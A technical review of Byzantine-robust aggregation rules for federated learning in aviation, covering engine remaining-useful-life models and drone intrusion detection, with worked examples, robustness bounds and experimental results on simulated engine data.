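# Byzantine fault tolerance in federated aviation systems: defending shared models against false updates

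## Shared learning in aviation and the clients that send false updates

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model without collecting the participants' data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The server combines these updates and returns the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too bulky to upload. In aviation research the clients are mostly airlines or drones. The term is unrelated to "federated architecture" in avionics, which means a separate computer for each function.

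Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a distributed system to keep working when some of its members behave arbitrarily, because they have broken down or someone is using them to do harm. Federated learning needs it because the server has no access to the data behind an update. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a deployed system, but left them outside the scope of their work.

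### Why airlines and drone fleets want a shared model

An engine's remaining useful life (RUL) is the number of cycles or flights it has left before failure. A model that predicts RUL has to learn from engines that ran until they failed, but airlines have very few of these. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025) point out in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* that operators maintain or replace safety-critical parts before they fail. As a result, most of the operators' sensor records don't include the true RUL. Several airlines together would have more failures to learn from.

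Airlines are reluctant to pool their data, and Landau and colleagues report that this is true even when the data are anonymised. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes engine telemetry as competitive intelligence that an operator cannot share with rivals or the aircraft's manufacturer without contractual and regulatory difficulties. Other airline data are even more sensitive. In *Privacy-preserving federated machine learning in ATM* (air traffic management), Ruiz, Rungger and colleagues say that an airline is unlikely to disclose the cost structure of its flights, its fuelling policies or aircraft weight, and data protection law restricts what it may share about passengers.

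Landau and colleagues gave each of six imaginary airlines the data of one simulated engine and tested the resulting models on three other engines. The models that the airlines trained alone had an average root mean square error (RMSE, the typical size of a prediction error) of 15.8 flights, compared with 9.9 for the federated model and 6.3 for a model trained on all the data in one place. Federation therefore provided much of the benefit of pooling the data. One airline would have done better alone, with an error of 8.6 flights, but it could not have known this beforehand because the result depended on its engine happening to fail in much the same way as the test engines.

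Alruwaili and Tunc (2026), in *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation*, point out that drones have limited batteries, processors and bandwidth. Sending all the swarm's network traffic to one ground station would congest the links, while a detector on a single drone may have too little data to recognise many attacks. Airliners in flight face a similar problem. Aussel, Chabridon and Petetin (2020), in *Combining Federated and Active Learning for Communication-efficient Distributed Failure Prediction in Aeronautics*, judged the links between aircraft and ground too slow and too expensive to carry all the data that aircraft systems generate. Privacy between aircraft and server hardly matters in their setting.

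Model updates can be small compared with sensor data. The engine model of Mitra and colleagues has 30,018 parameters, so a client that sends an update in each of fifty rounds transmits about 1.5 million numbers. A separate study by Landau and colleagues started with 89 million sensor measurements.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the clients.
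2. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $m_k$ data samples and arrives at slightly different parameters, $w^{(k)}$.
3. The client sends back the difference, $\delta_k = w^{(k)} - w_t$. This list of numbers is the update.
4. The server turns the $n$ updates into one, adds it to $w_t$, and so obtains the model for the next round.

The formula that the server uses in the last step is the aggregation rule. The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, a mean of the updates weighted by each client's amount of data:

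$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{m_k}{m}\,\delta_k, \qquad m = \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k$$

In some versions, including Landau and colleagues', clients send their complete parameters and the server averages them. The result is the same because the averaging weights add up to one.

Suppose a shared parameter is 1.00, and three airlines hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the data. Their training suggests changes of +0.10, +0.20 and −0.10. The server computes the weighted sum 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.02 = +0.09, and the parameter moves to 1.09. If the smallest airline sends −10 instead of −0.10, the sum becomes 0.05 + 0.06 − 2.00 = −1.89, and the parameter moves to −0.89. The formula does not limit how far one client can change the result. The weights do not prevent this either, because the server never receives the data and has to accept the sample count $m_k$ that each client reports.

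A single bad client makes up a larger share of a small federation. McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, with a random fraction of a very large population taking part in each round, but there are not many airlines. Mitra and colleagues used four clients in their main experiments, all present in every round and each training for two passes over its data, so one bad client was a quarter of the federation.

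### What researchers have tried, and what is in service

Engine prognostics is the use most directly relevant to airlines, but it is still a research topic. Ozdemir, Kalawsky and Mabkhot, in their 2026 conference paper *Evaluating the Impact of Data Partitioning and Client Selection*, call federated learning "increasingly explored" for this purpose. Across 1,728 training runs, they found that how an experimenter divides the engines among clients and picks clients for each round can materially change the reported accuracy, whatever the underlying model. This is a reason to be careful with small differences between published results.

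The engine studies discussed here rely on simulated data from NASA. C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) simulates turbofan engines until they fail. Its four subsets, FD001 to FD004, contain 709 training engines in total, each with 21 sensor channels. The subsets differ in whether the engines run under one operating condition or six, and in whether only the high-pressure compressor degrades or the fan does too. Its successor, N-CMAPSS, simulates engines under real flight conditions from first flight to failure, with 28 sensors. C-MAPSS has no missing values, so researchers who want to study a broken sensor have to add the fault themselves.

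In a second group of studies, researchers train intrusion detectors, models that tell normal network traffic from an attack. Alruwaili and Tunc ran theirs on Raspberry Pi 4 boards, small computers that stood in for the drones, and reached about 98.6 per cent accuracy on traffic from a recent drone-network dataset. The earlier studies in their comparison were all simulations, and one group had tested its drone framework on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For aircraft networks, *Federated Learning Augmented Cybersecurity for SDN-Based Aeronautical Communication Network* (2025) describes another simulation, with 96 per cent accuracy on NSL-KDD, a general-purpose network-traffic dataset from 2009.

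Khan, Gaba and Gurtov used data closer to real traffic in *A Federated Learning Based Security for Controller-Pilot Data Link Communication*. Controller-pilot data link lets air traffic controllers send clearances, routes and speeds to the cockpit by text message. The messages are unencrypted, and the researchers collected 4,040 of them in three days with a cheap radio receiver near Stockholm's Arlanda airport. They then used a neural network to generate 4,040 imitation attack messages and trained a detector to tell the two sets apart. They propose making Sweden's eleven air traffic service centres the clients, with Arlanda's as the server. The federated detector beat both the centrally trained and the locally trained ones. However, the test did not include human attackers who know the procedures, and their messages are harder to detect than the output of one message generator.

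The trial with the best claim to operational data was AICHAIN, a European project in which Ruiz and colleagues improved predictions of take-off times and routes by using private data from SWISS International Air Lines. The *AICHAIN* page of SESAR JU, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, lists the project as exploratory research completed in November 2022, with larger trials and more airlines as a possible next step. Ruiz and colleagues assumed in their experiments that every participant was honest.

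No airline or drone operator is publicly known to have a federated model in service. iFactory's *Federated Learning for Aviation*, a vendor's sales page, advertises fewer unscheduled engine removals at airlines that use such models, but it names no airline, so the figure deserves little weight. Airlines do buy predictive maintenance from suppliers' platforms. Airbus (2024) counted some 11,600 aircraft connected to its Skywise platform in late 2024, and according to Airbus (2026), the US carrier JetBlue signed up for a Skywise maintenance service in April 2026. Airlines therefore seem more reluctant to share data with rivals than with suppliers, and a federated scheme among airlines would have to compete with these services.

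### Where false updates come from

A Byzantine client may send arbitrary updates, either because of a fault or on purpose. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied this idea to model training, where up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may send any list of numbers. Whoever sets up the federation must assume a value for $f$ in advance, without knowing which clients will go wrong or how many.

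The term "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them may be traitors. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues.

Faulty hardware can lead an airline to send false updates without any intent to deceive. Suppose the temperature probe at the compressor outlet of one airline's engines starts to read erratically. The airline runs its training exactly as agreed and computes its update correctly, but from wrong data. Landau and colleagues warn that under FedAvg, noise from faulty sensors like these at one airline can degrade the model for all.

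Then there is the channel between client and server. An airliner that reports by satellite may lose its connection halfway through a round, or interference may corrupt the numbers on the way down. Blanchard and colleagues count silence as a false update too: if nothing arrives from a client, the server enters a zero for every parameter. In the three-airline example, losing the largest airline that way cuts the step from +0.09 to +0.04. (A server that recomputed the weights over the two remaining airlines would get +0.08.)

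Some participants in aviation could have a motive to send false updates. Mitra and colleagues imagine two competing suppliers who each sabotage the federation without communicating. Alruwaili and Tunc average the models from a swarm of drones with equal weight and without checking the sender, so a captured drone could push the swarm's detector towards ignoring the attack its captor plans. These attacks are hypothetical, and in such experiments the researchers simulate the attackers in code.

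A single defence is used against bad probes, dropped links and saboteurs mainly because the server cannot tell which of them caused a faulty update. It receives only a list of numbers, with no sensor log or maintenance record to check it against. Encryption and authentication can stop a stranger from altering an update in transit, but they do not stop faulty updates from an airline with a broken probe or a dishonest airline with a valid certificate. A rule that withstands any $f$ lists of numbers, however they were produced, covers all these cases.

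A rule designed for the worst case makes no use of the simple remedies that exist for some faults, such as a checksum for corrupted bits or a plausibility test on the sensor before training starts. It may also penalize honest clients. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues count clients whose data legitimately differ from everyone else's among the senders of "defective" updates, and an airline with an unusual fleet is such a client. In practice an operator would want the simple checks as well as the robust rule.

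### What an attacker can alter, control and know

A malicious client can train on false data, or it can train honestly and then falsify the update. Mitra and colleagues tested both attacks on engine data. In their label-flipping attack, the client reverses the label that marks an engine as within 30 cycles of failure, leaves the sensor readings alone, and trains as usual; the resulting update has a normal size. In their scaling attack, the client computes a proper update and multiplies it by −10 or −2, which drives the shared model away from a good solution. Multiplying by −10 makes the update ten times as long and easy to notice, but multiplying by −2 only doubles its length, so a simple length check may miss it.

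The same distinction applies without any intent. A faulty probe produces false data, and a corrupted transmission produces a false update.

Falsifying an update may give an attacker less of an advantage over poisoning the training data than it seems to. A client that falsifies its update can send any numbers, while an update from real training has to correspond to some dataset. But Mitra and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues that the two threats are equivalent in theory. A defence that only screens for unusually large updates is therefore not enough.

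Attackers also differ in aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, whereas a backdoor plants a hidden rule that acts only on inputs containing a chosen pattern. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" only for attempts to stop the model from converging, and "poisoning" for attempts to make it converge to the wrong answers. Here "Byzantine" covers both.

Studies are hard to compare when their attackers differ in what they control or what they know. Mitra and colleagues assume an attacker that completely controls one or two of the four clients, including their data and training code. It sees the shared model in every round but not the honest clients' data. Blanchard and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, which controls up to $f$ clients acting in concert and knows the aggregation rule and every honest update before it chooses its own. Both groups assume a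 reliable server that the attacker does not control.

Full knowledge of the other clients' updates sounds unrealistic for a group of airlines, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues agree that a real attacker would not normally have it. They also show how it could come close. Every client receives the shared model before and after each round, and under FedAvg the difference between the two is the weighted sum of all the updates. A client that knows its own share of the data can subtract its own part:

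$$\sum_{j \neq k} \frac{m_j}{m}\,\delta_j = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - \frac{m_k}{m}\,\delta_k$$

That gives the attacker the combined contribution of all the other clients in the round just finished. Late in training, when the model is nearly settled, updates change little between rounds, so the last round's sum is a good estimate of the next round's. The attacker can make this estimate from the copies of the model that the server already sends it, without an insider at another airline.

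## How robust aggregation rules limit a false update

Averaging has no defence against a false update because every update enters the sum in full. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for any rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and adds them up. Suppose client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the server to arrive at some list of numbers $U$. It sends

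$$\delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i\,\delta_i\right)$$

The other clients' contributions cancel, and the server computes exactly $U$. Changing the weights would not prevent this, because the attacker can offset a smaller weight by sending a larger update, and the server would have to know which client is Byzantine to set its weight to zero. If the attacker can only estimate the honest clients' weighted sum, for instance from successive copies of the shared model, the result differs from $U$ by the error in that estimate.

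For example, five equally weighted clients might train a model with two parameters. Four honest clients send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.9, 2.1) and (1.1, 2.1), which average (1.05, 2.0). The fifth sends (−10, −20). The mean of all five is (−1.16, −2.4), so both parameters move in the wrong direction. If the fifth client knew the other updates, it could send (−9.45, −18) to make the mean (−1.05, −2.0), which is the honest average with its signs reversed.

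A robust aggregation rule limits how much one update can change the shared model. The rules below differ in how they do this and in how many honest clients they need.

### Treating each parameter separately

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle one parameter at a time. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle one of the $n$ values it received for that parameter. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it sorts the values, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest:

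$$F_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),j}$$

Here $x_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value for parameter $j$.

In the example, the sorted values are −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 for the first parameter and −20, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 for the second. The median is (1.0, 2.0), and the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ is (1.0, 1.97). Neither result would change if the fifth client had sent numbers a million times larger.

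Both rules need $n > 2f$. A false value can then survive the trimming only if it lies between two honest ones, because at least $f$ values lie on each side of it and at most $f-1$ of those are false. The attacker can still shift the result slightly by sending a very low value, which makes the server drop an honest high one. This is why the first parameter comes out at 1.0 instead of 1.05.

The trimmed mean also depends on a good guess of $f$. Suppose the fourth client sends (−10, −20) as well, while the server still drops only one value at each end. One false value then stays in each sum, and the trimmed mean is (−2.7, −5.4). The median does not require $f$ and gives (0.9, 1.8) for the same updates.

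Yin and colleagues worked out how much accuracy the protection costs. Let each client hold $s$ independent samples from the same source. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the trimmed mean then leads to an error in the learned parameters of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

The first term is the error the Byzantine clients add, and the second is the ordinary statistical error from $ns$ samples. No algorithm can do better on strongly convex problems, whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl. The median adds a term of $1/s$, which hardly matters if each client has at least as many samples as there are clients. Airlines would easily meet that condition. The other assumptions are harder to meet, since neural networks are not strongly convex, successive readings from one engine resemble each other, and airlines fly different engines.

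Large models are harder to protect because an attacker can shift every parameter slightly, keeping each within the range of the honest values, and the small errors add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), both rules can have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Byzantine share, $d$ the number of parameters and $\sigma$ a bound on the honest updates' standard deviation in any one direction. The best estimators known achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For an engine model with 30,018 parameters, like that of Mitra and colleagues, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 173. Under Yin and colleagues' stronger assumptions about how the honest values are distributed, the error is smaller when the Byzantine share is small, but the factor $\sqrt{d}$ remains in the worst case.

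### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as one point in space. It is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the updates:

$$F = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k \,\lVert z - \delta_k \rVert$$

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so an update ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. The geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances, so equally weighted updates pull with the same strength from any distance. In the example, the second and third updates lie in exactly opposite directions from the first, (1.0, 2.0), so their pulls cancel. The pulls of the fourth update and the false one mostly cancel, leaving about a third of one client's pull. That is too little to move the point away from the first update, so the geometric median is (1.0, 2.0).

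No general formula gives this point directly. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute it with a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, a method from 1937:

1. Start from some point $z$.
2. Give each update the weight $\beta_k = \alpha_k / \max(\nu, \lVert z - \delta_k\rVert)$, where $\nu$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
3. Replace $z$ by the average of the updates under these weights, and repeat.

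Three to five repetitions were enough in tests by Pillutla and colleagues. They designed the method for secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the combined updates to the server. Each repetition then requires another exchange with the clients, and the researchers put the total communication at three times that of FedAvg. The clients also have to compute their own $\beta_k$ correctly, so the method assumes that no client cheats during the aggregation itself. A server that can read the individual updates can run the repetitions on its own, without the extra communication or the reliance on clients to compute $\beta_k$.

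Let $\theta$ be the Byzantine clients' share of the total weight. If $\theta$ is below one half, the distance from the geometric median to any chosen point is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. The factor is 2.7 at a share of 20 per cent and 11 at 45 per cent. What matters here is weight, and under data-based weights a single large airline can hold half of it. The guarantee would not cover a false update from the airline with 50 per cent of the data in the earlier three-airline example. Equal weights would solve this, and they would also remove any gain from overstating the amount of data. The cost is that an airline with ten engines then counts as much as one with a thousand.

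Pillutla and colleagues tested the geometric median on handwriting recognition with 1,000 simulated devices and on text prediction with 628. When the corrupted devices chose updates to reverse the weighted mean, FedAvg diverged in all but one setting, while the geometric median still converged. When the devices trained properly on corrupted data, the geometric median did better than FedAvg on a simple linear model but about the same on two neural networks. A broken sensor produces this second kind of update, so withstanding crude sabotage is weak evidence that a rule will cope with faults.

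### Krum: choosing one update

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, involves no averaging. The server looks for the update that lies closest to its neighbours and uses it as the result:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client $i$, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, a set written $N_i$. The sum is the client's score:
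$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \delta_i - \delta_j \rVert^2$$
3. It takes the update with the lowest score.

With five clients and $f = 1$, each score has two terms:

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.08 + 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (0.9, 2.1) | 0.02 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4 | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.02 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
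| 5 (false) | (−10, −20) | 600.68 + 605.00 | 1205.68 |

The server therefore uses (1.0, 2.0).

The score covers only near neighbours to prevent collusion. If it covered all the other updates, the update nearest the overall mean would have the lowest score and be selected. All but one of the attackers could send enormous updates to drag the mean far away, and the last attacker could send that mean as its own update, which would be selected.

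A server can calculate Krum scores even when the federation is too small for Krum's guarantee to hold. Each score uses a client's $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and there must be at least one, so $n$ must be at least $f + 3$. The proof also requires at least one of those neighbours to be honest. Up to $f$ of them may be false, which leaves as few as $n - 2f - 2$ honest ones, so the guarantee requires $n$ to be at least $2f + 3$. For one Byzantine client, the server can calculate scores with four clients in total, but the guarantee requires five.

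Mitra and colleagues run Krum with four clients and $f = 1$, so each score is the distance to a single neighbour. Two clients that sent identical false updates would both score zero, and the server would use one of those updates. Krum did survive the coordinated attack that they tried on engine data. In the example with five clients, if two clients send (−10, −20), each of their scores also includes the squared distance to a second neighbour, which is about 600, so the server again takes (1.0, 2.0).

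A small change to the score closes most of this gap. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that leaves out the $f$ farthest updates instead of $f+1$, and proves it robust for every $n > 2f$, so four clients are enough for $f = 1$. Anyone who reports Krum results for a small federation should say which version they ran.

The original proof has a second condition, which limits how much the honest updates can vary. With five clients, one of them Byzantine, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) must be less than about 24 per cent of the gradient's length. With twenty clients, two of them Byzantine, the limit is about 14 per cent. Late in training the gradient shrinks while the variation remains, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and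 colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat.

Krum's computing time grows with the square of the number of clients, as $n^2(d + \log n)$ for $n$ clients and $d$ parameters. With four airlines and 30,018 parameters, Krum compares six pairs of updates and calculates about 180,000 squared differences per round, which takes far less computation than training. With a thousand drones and the same model, it would calculate about 15 billion squared differences per round.

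### Multi-Krum

Krum uses only one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum uses more of them by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example with $m = 4$, the server averages the four honest updates and gets (1.05, 2.0).

Blanchard and colleagues suggested two ways of doing this. The first is to run Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time. They sketched a proof for this method, which needs $n - m > 2f + 2$. The second takes less computation because it computes the scores once and keeps the best $m$, but they left its robustness as an open question. People used it anyway, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, list several studies that prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proves that the second method is robust with the modified score, for any $n > 2f$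 and any $m$ up to $n - f$. Bareilles and colleagues use the same score and calculate upper and lower bounds on the error relative to the spread of the honest updates.

The guarantee is strongest when $m$ is $n - f$, the largest value permitted. But if the server sets $f$ below the actual number of false updates, fewer than $n - f$ updates are honest, so the average must include at least one false update.

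### Errors concentrated in one parameter

Krum compares updates by distance, which combines the differences across all parameters, so a large error in one parameter can be hidden in a large model. Suppose two honest engine updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of 30,018 parameters, which puts them about 1.7 apart. An attacker could send the honest average for every parameter except one and be wrong by 1.2 in that one, more than a hundred times the usual difference. The false update would be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other, and Krum might well select it.

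*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified this weakness and proposed Bulyan, which combines selection by distance with a check on each parameter. *FedGraM* (2025), a more recent defence against untargeted attacks, sets out the procedure:

1. Apply a basic rule such as Krum, move the update closest to its result into a selection, and repeat with the remaining updates until the selection holds $n - 2f$.
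2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the $n - 4f$ values closest to it.

The second step stops an outlying value in one parameter from getting through just because the rest of the update looks normal. However, Bulyan needs a larger federation, with $n \geq 4f + 3$. Tolerating one Byzantine client requires seven clients in all, and tolerating two requires eleven. The five-client example and the four-client federation of Mitra and colleagues are both too small.

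Bulyan also discards many values from honest clients. With seven clients, it averages only three values for each parameter. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, developed multi-Bulyan to discard fewer of them. They proved that it learns at $(n-f)/n$ of the speed of plain averaging, so it is almost as fast when nearly all the clients are honest.

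### Centred clipping and momentum

Some of these rules can spoil a model even when no client is Byzantine. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple case in which an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are.

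They found the same problem on MNIST's handwritten digits after making each digit half as common as the one before. Sixteen machines trained on shares of the same mixed data, using one image at a time. With Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, the model learned only the two most common digits, and its accuracy stopped at 75 per cent. The trimmed mean and the new rule described below did not have this limit.

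In engine data, the rare cases are engines close to failure, which matter most. An aggregation rule that favors values near the middle could suppress what clients learn from these engines. The effect should be weaker than on MNIST, because an airline's update reflects many records rather than one, but the risk is still a reason to measure errors near failure separately.

The rule that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, centred clipping, keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally the result of the previous round. It shortens any update that lies more than a radius $\tau$ from $v$, and then averages:

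$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \delta_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the previous result in the example was (1.1, 1.9) and the server sets $\tau = 0.5$. The four honest updates all lie within 0.3 of that point, so the server leaves them unchanged. The false update is about 24.5 away, so the server shortens its difference from that point to 0.5. The new result is (1.01, 1.89). Whatever one client sends, it can move the result by at most $\tau/n$, which is 0.1 here.

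The computing time grows linearly with $n$. One pass is usually enough and also works with secure aggregation. The rule's performance depends heavily on $v$ and $\tau$. If $\tau$ is much larger than the honest differences, the rule is nearly a plain mean, and if it is very small, the model can hardly learn.

The formal guarantee covers a Byzantine share of up to 10 per cent, so a federation would need at least ten clients to tolerate one Byzantine client. The guarantee also contains a constant of 4,000, so it cannot be used to predict the actual error. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise either number. Centred clipping performed much better in their experiments than the theorem guarantees. They trained an image classifier on 25 machines, of which five were Byzantine in most tests and eleven in one, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost all the tests.

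They combined it with momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients $g_{i,t}$ and sends in their place:

$$\mu_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,\mu_{i,t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, momentum averages updates over roughly the last ten rounds. Random variation in the honest updates partly cancels, but a small push in the same direction every round does not, so the push becomes easier to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such pushes can cause a permanent error in a rule with no memory of earlier rounds, even on simple problems. In their tests, momentum generally improved the older rules too. Momentum requires the same clients to take part over many rounds, which suits airlines better than drones that come and go.

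### A common definition of robustness

The original papers proved different things under different assumptions, so their guarantees are hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a single definition. Let $S$ be any group of $n - f$ clients and $\bar\delta_S$ the average of their updates. A rule $F$ is robust if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for all possible updates and every such group,

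$$\lVert F(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) - \bar\delta_S \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert \delta_i - \bar\delta_S\rVert^2$$

The left side is the squared error if the clients in $S$ are the honest ones. The sum on the right, divided by $n-f$, is the spread of their updates. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server cannot identify the honest clients. If the honest clients all send the same update, the spread is zero and the server must return exactly that update.

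In the worked example, the honest spread is 0.0275. The squared error is 0.09 times the spread for the median, 0.13 times for the trimmed mean, and about 880 times for the plain mean. The plain mean's error grows without limit as the false update grows, so no $\kappa$ exists for it.

Allouah and colleagues calculated values of $\kappa$ for the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues later improved the one for Krum and added Multi-Krum. Their formulas give these upper bounds for two sizes of federation:

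| Rule | 5 clients, 1 Byzantine | 20 clients, 2 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum with $m = n - f$ | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Krum, modified score | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Lowest value possible for any rule | 0.33 | 0.13 |

These bounds describe the worst case over all conceivable updates, so a rule with a smaller bound can still do worse against a particular attack. The trimmed mean has the best bounds here, yet it failed against coordinated attackers on engine data, while Krum withstood them. However, the trimmed mean's bound falls towards zero as the Byzantine share does, whereas Allouah and colleagues proved that $\kappa$ for the two medians and Krum never falls below one third, however many honest clients join.

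Allouah and colleagues' constants for the median and trimmed mean do not depend on the number of parameters, $d$, while the 2022 comparison had a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. These results are consistent because the spread in the definition is a total over all parameters, so it already grows with the model.

Most of the convergence proofs assume that each client sends the gradient from one training step. In Mitra and colleagues' engine study, each client makes two full passes over its data before sending an update. The bound on a single aggregation still applies to any vectors the clients send, but the proof that training as a whole converges does not automatically apply.

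### Why one half is the limit

Allouah and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can be robust unless $n > 2f$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $f$ is the number that may be Byzantine. Their construction can be illustrated with four airlines, two of which may be Byzantine. For one parameter, two airlines send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 0 are honest, the honest values have zero spread, so the server must return exactly 0. By the same reasoning, it must return exactly 1 if the other two are honest. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any rule will be wrong in one of them. The 1 could be replaced with a million or any larger number, so the error has no upper limit.

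Protection weakens well before that point. They also show that $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every rule. With ten clients, this minimum rises from 0.125 for one Byzantine client to 2 for four.

This limit is severe for aviation because the federations are small. A federation of three or four airlines can be guaranteed protection against at most one Byzantine member, and a federation of five or six against at most two. No aggregation rule that uses only the updates can raise these numbers. The server would need other information, such as the results of testing each submitted model on trusted data.

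### What researchers use now

Most of these rules date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers still work with them. In 2026, Mitra and colleagues compared FedAvg with the trimmed mean, the median and Krum, which they called the canonical robust rules. Newer systems also use the geometric median. *FedReFT* (2025), a method for adapting pre-trained models in a federation, computes it with Weiszfeld's algorithm to combine updates that are noisy or differ between clients.

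Newer work often adds a step to an old rule. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing average groups of updates before applying the robust rule, to cope with honest clients whose data differ. Mitra and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in engine prognostics. In one, Tallat and colleagues proposed a "mutation-driven" rule. In the other, Li combined a record of each client's reputation with a limit on the size of its updates. Each study tested one new defence against one kind of attack, so it is too early to say that either improves on Krum.

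Another approach is clustering, in which the server groups clients whose updates point in similar directions and can train a separate model, or part of one, for each group. Mitra and colleagues use it to serve honest airlines whose engines fail in different ways. As a defence, clustering would face a familiar problem, because a small group of similar updates may come from colluding attackers or from the only two airlines that fly a particular engine.

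## Attacks on engine-health models: which rules held

Mitra and colleagues attacked a simulated federation of four engine operators and compared how well FedAvg, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum protected the shared model. When two of the four clients sent false updates, only Krum kept the model usable. When only one client attacked, however, the median had a lower average error than Krum in seven of nine tests across three versions of the experiment.

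### The test federation

The engines came from FD001 and FD003, two C-MAPSS subsets with 100 training engines each, and every client received 50 of them. In the fleets of clients 1 and 2, only the high-pressure compressor degrades. Clients 3 and 4 also have engines with a degrading fan. All the engines run under the same operating condition. Client 3 was the attacker in the single-attacker tests. Client 4 joined it in the two-attacker test, so the attackers in that test held both fleets with fan faults.

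The shared model is a small neural network that takes 30 consecutive cycles of readings from 17 sensors. It predicts the engine's remaining useful life (RUL) and whether the engine is within 30 cycles of failure. Any RUL above 125 cycles counts as 125, a common convention with these data.

Each run lasted fifty rounds. The researchers repeated it with five random seeds and measured the error on 200 engines that no client had trained on, 100 from each subset. For comparison, a model trained on all the data in one place had an RMSE of 13.8 cycles, and the models that clients trained alone averaged 17.9.

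### Errors under each attack

The table shows the RMSE in cycles, averaged over the five seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Attack | FedAvg | Median and trimmed mean | Krum ($f=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 ± 0.8 | 16.7 ± 0.5 | 18.7 ± 1.7 |
| One client reverses its failure labels | 28.7 ± 2.2 | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 23.8 ± 10.0 |
| One client multiplies its update by −2 | 73.6 ± 6.1 | 25.3 ± 9.0 | 23.8 ± 10.0 |
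| One client multiplies its update by −10 | 84.0 ± 0.0 | 25.8 ± 8.7 | 23.8 ± 10.0 |
| Two clients multiply their updates by −10 | 84.0 ± 0.0 | 84.0 ± 0.0 | 24.0 ± 9.9 |

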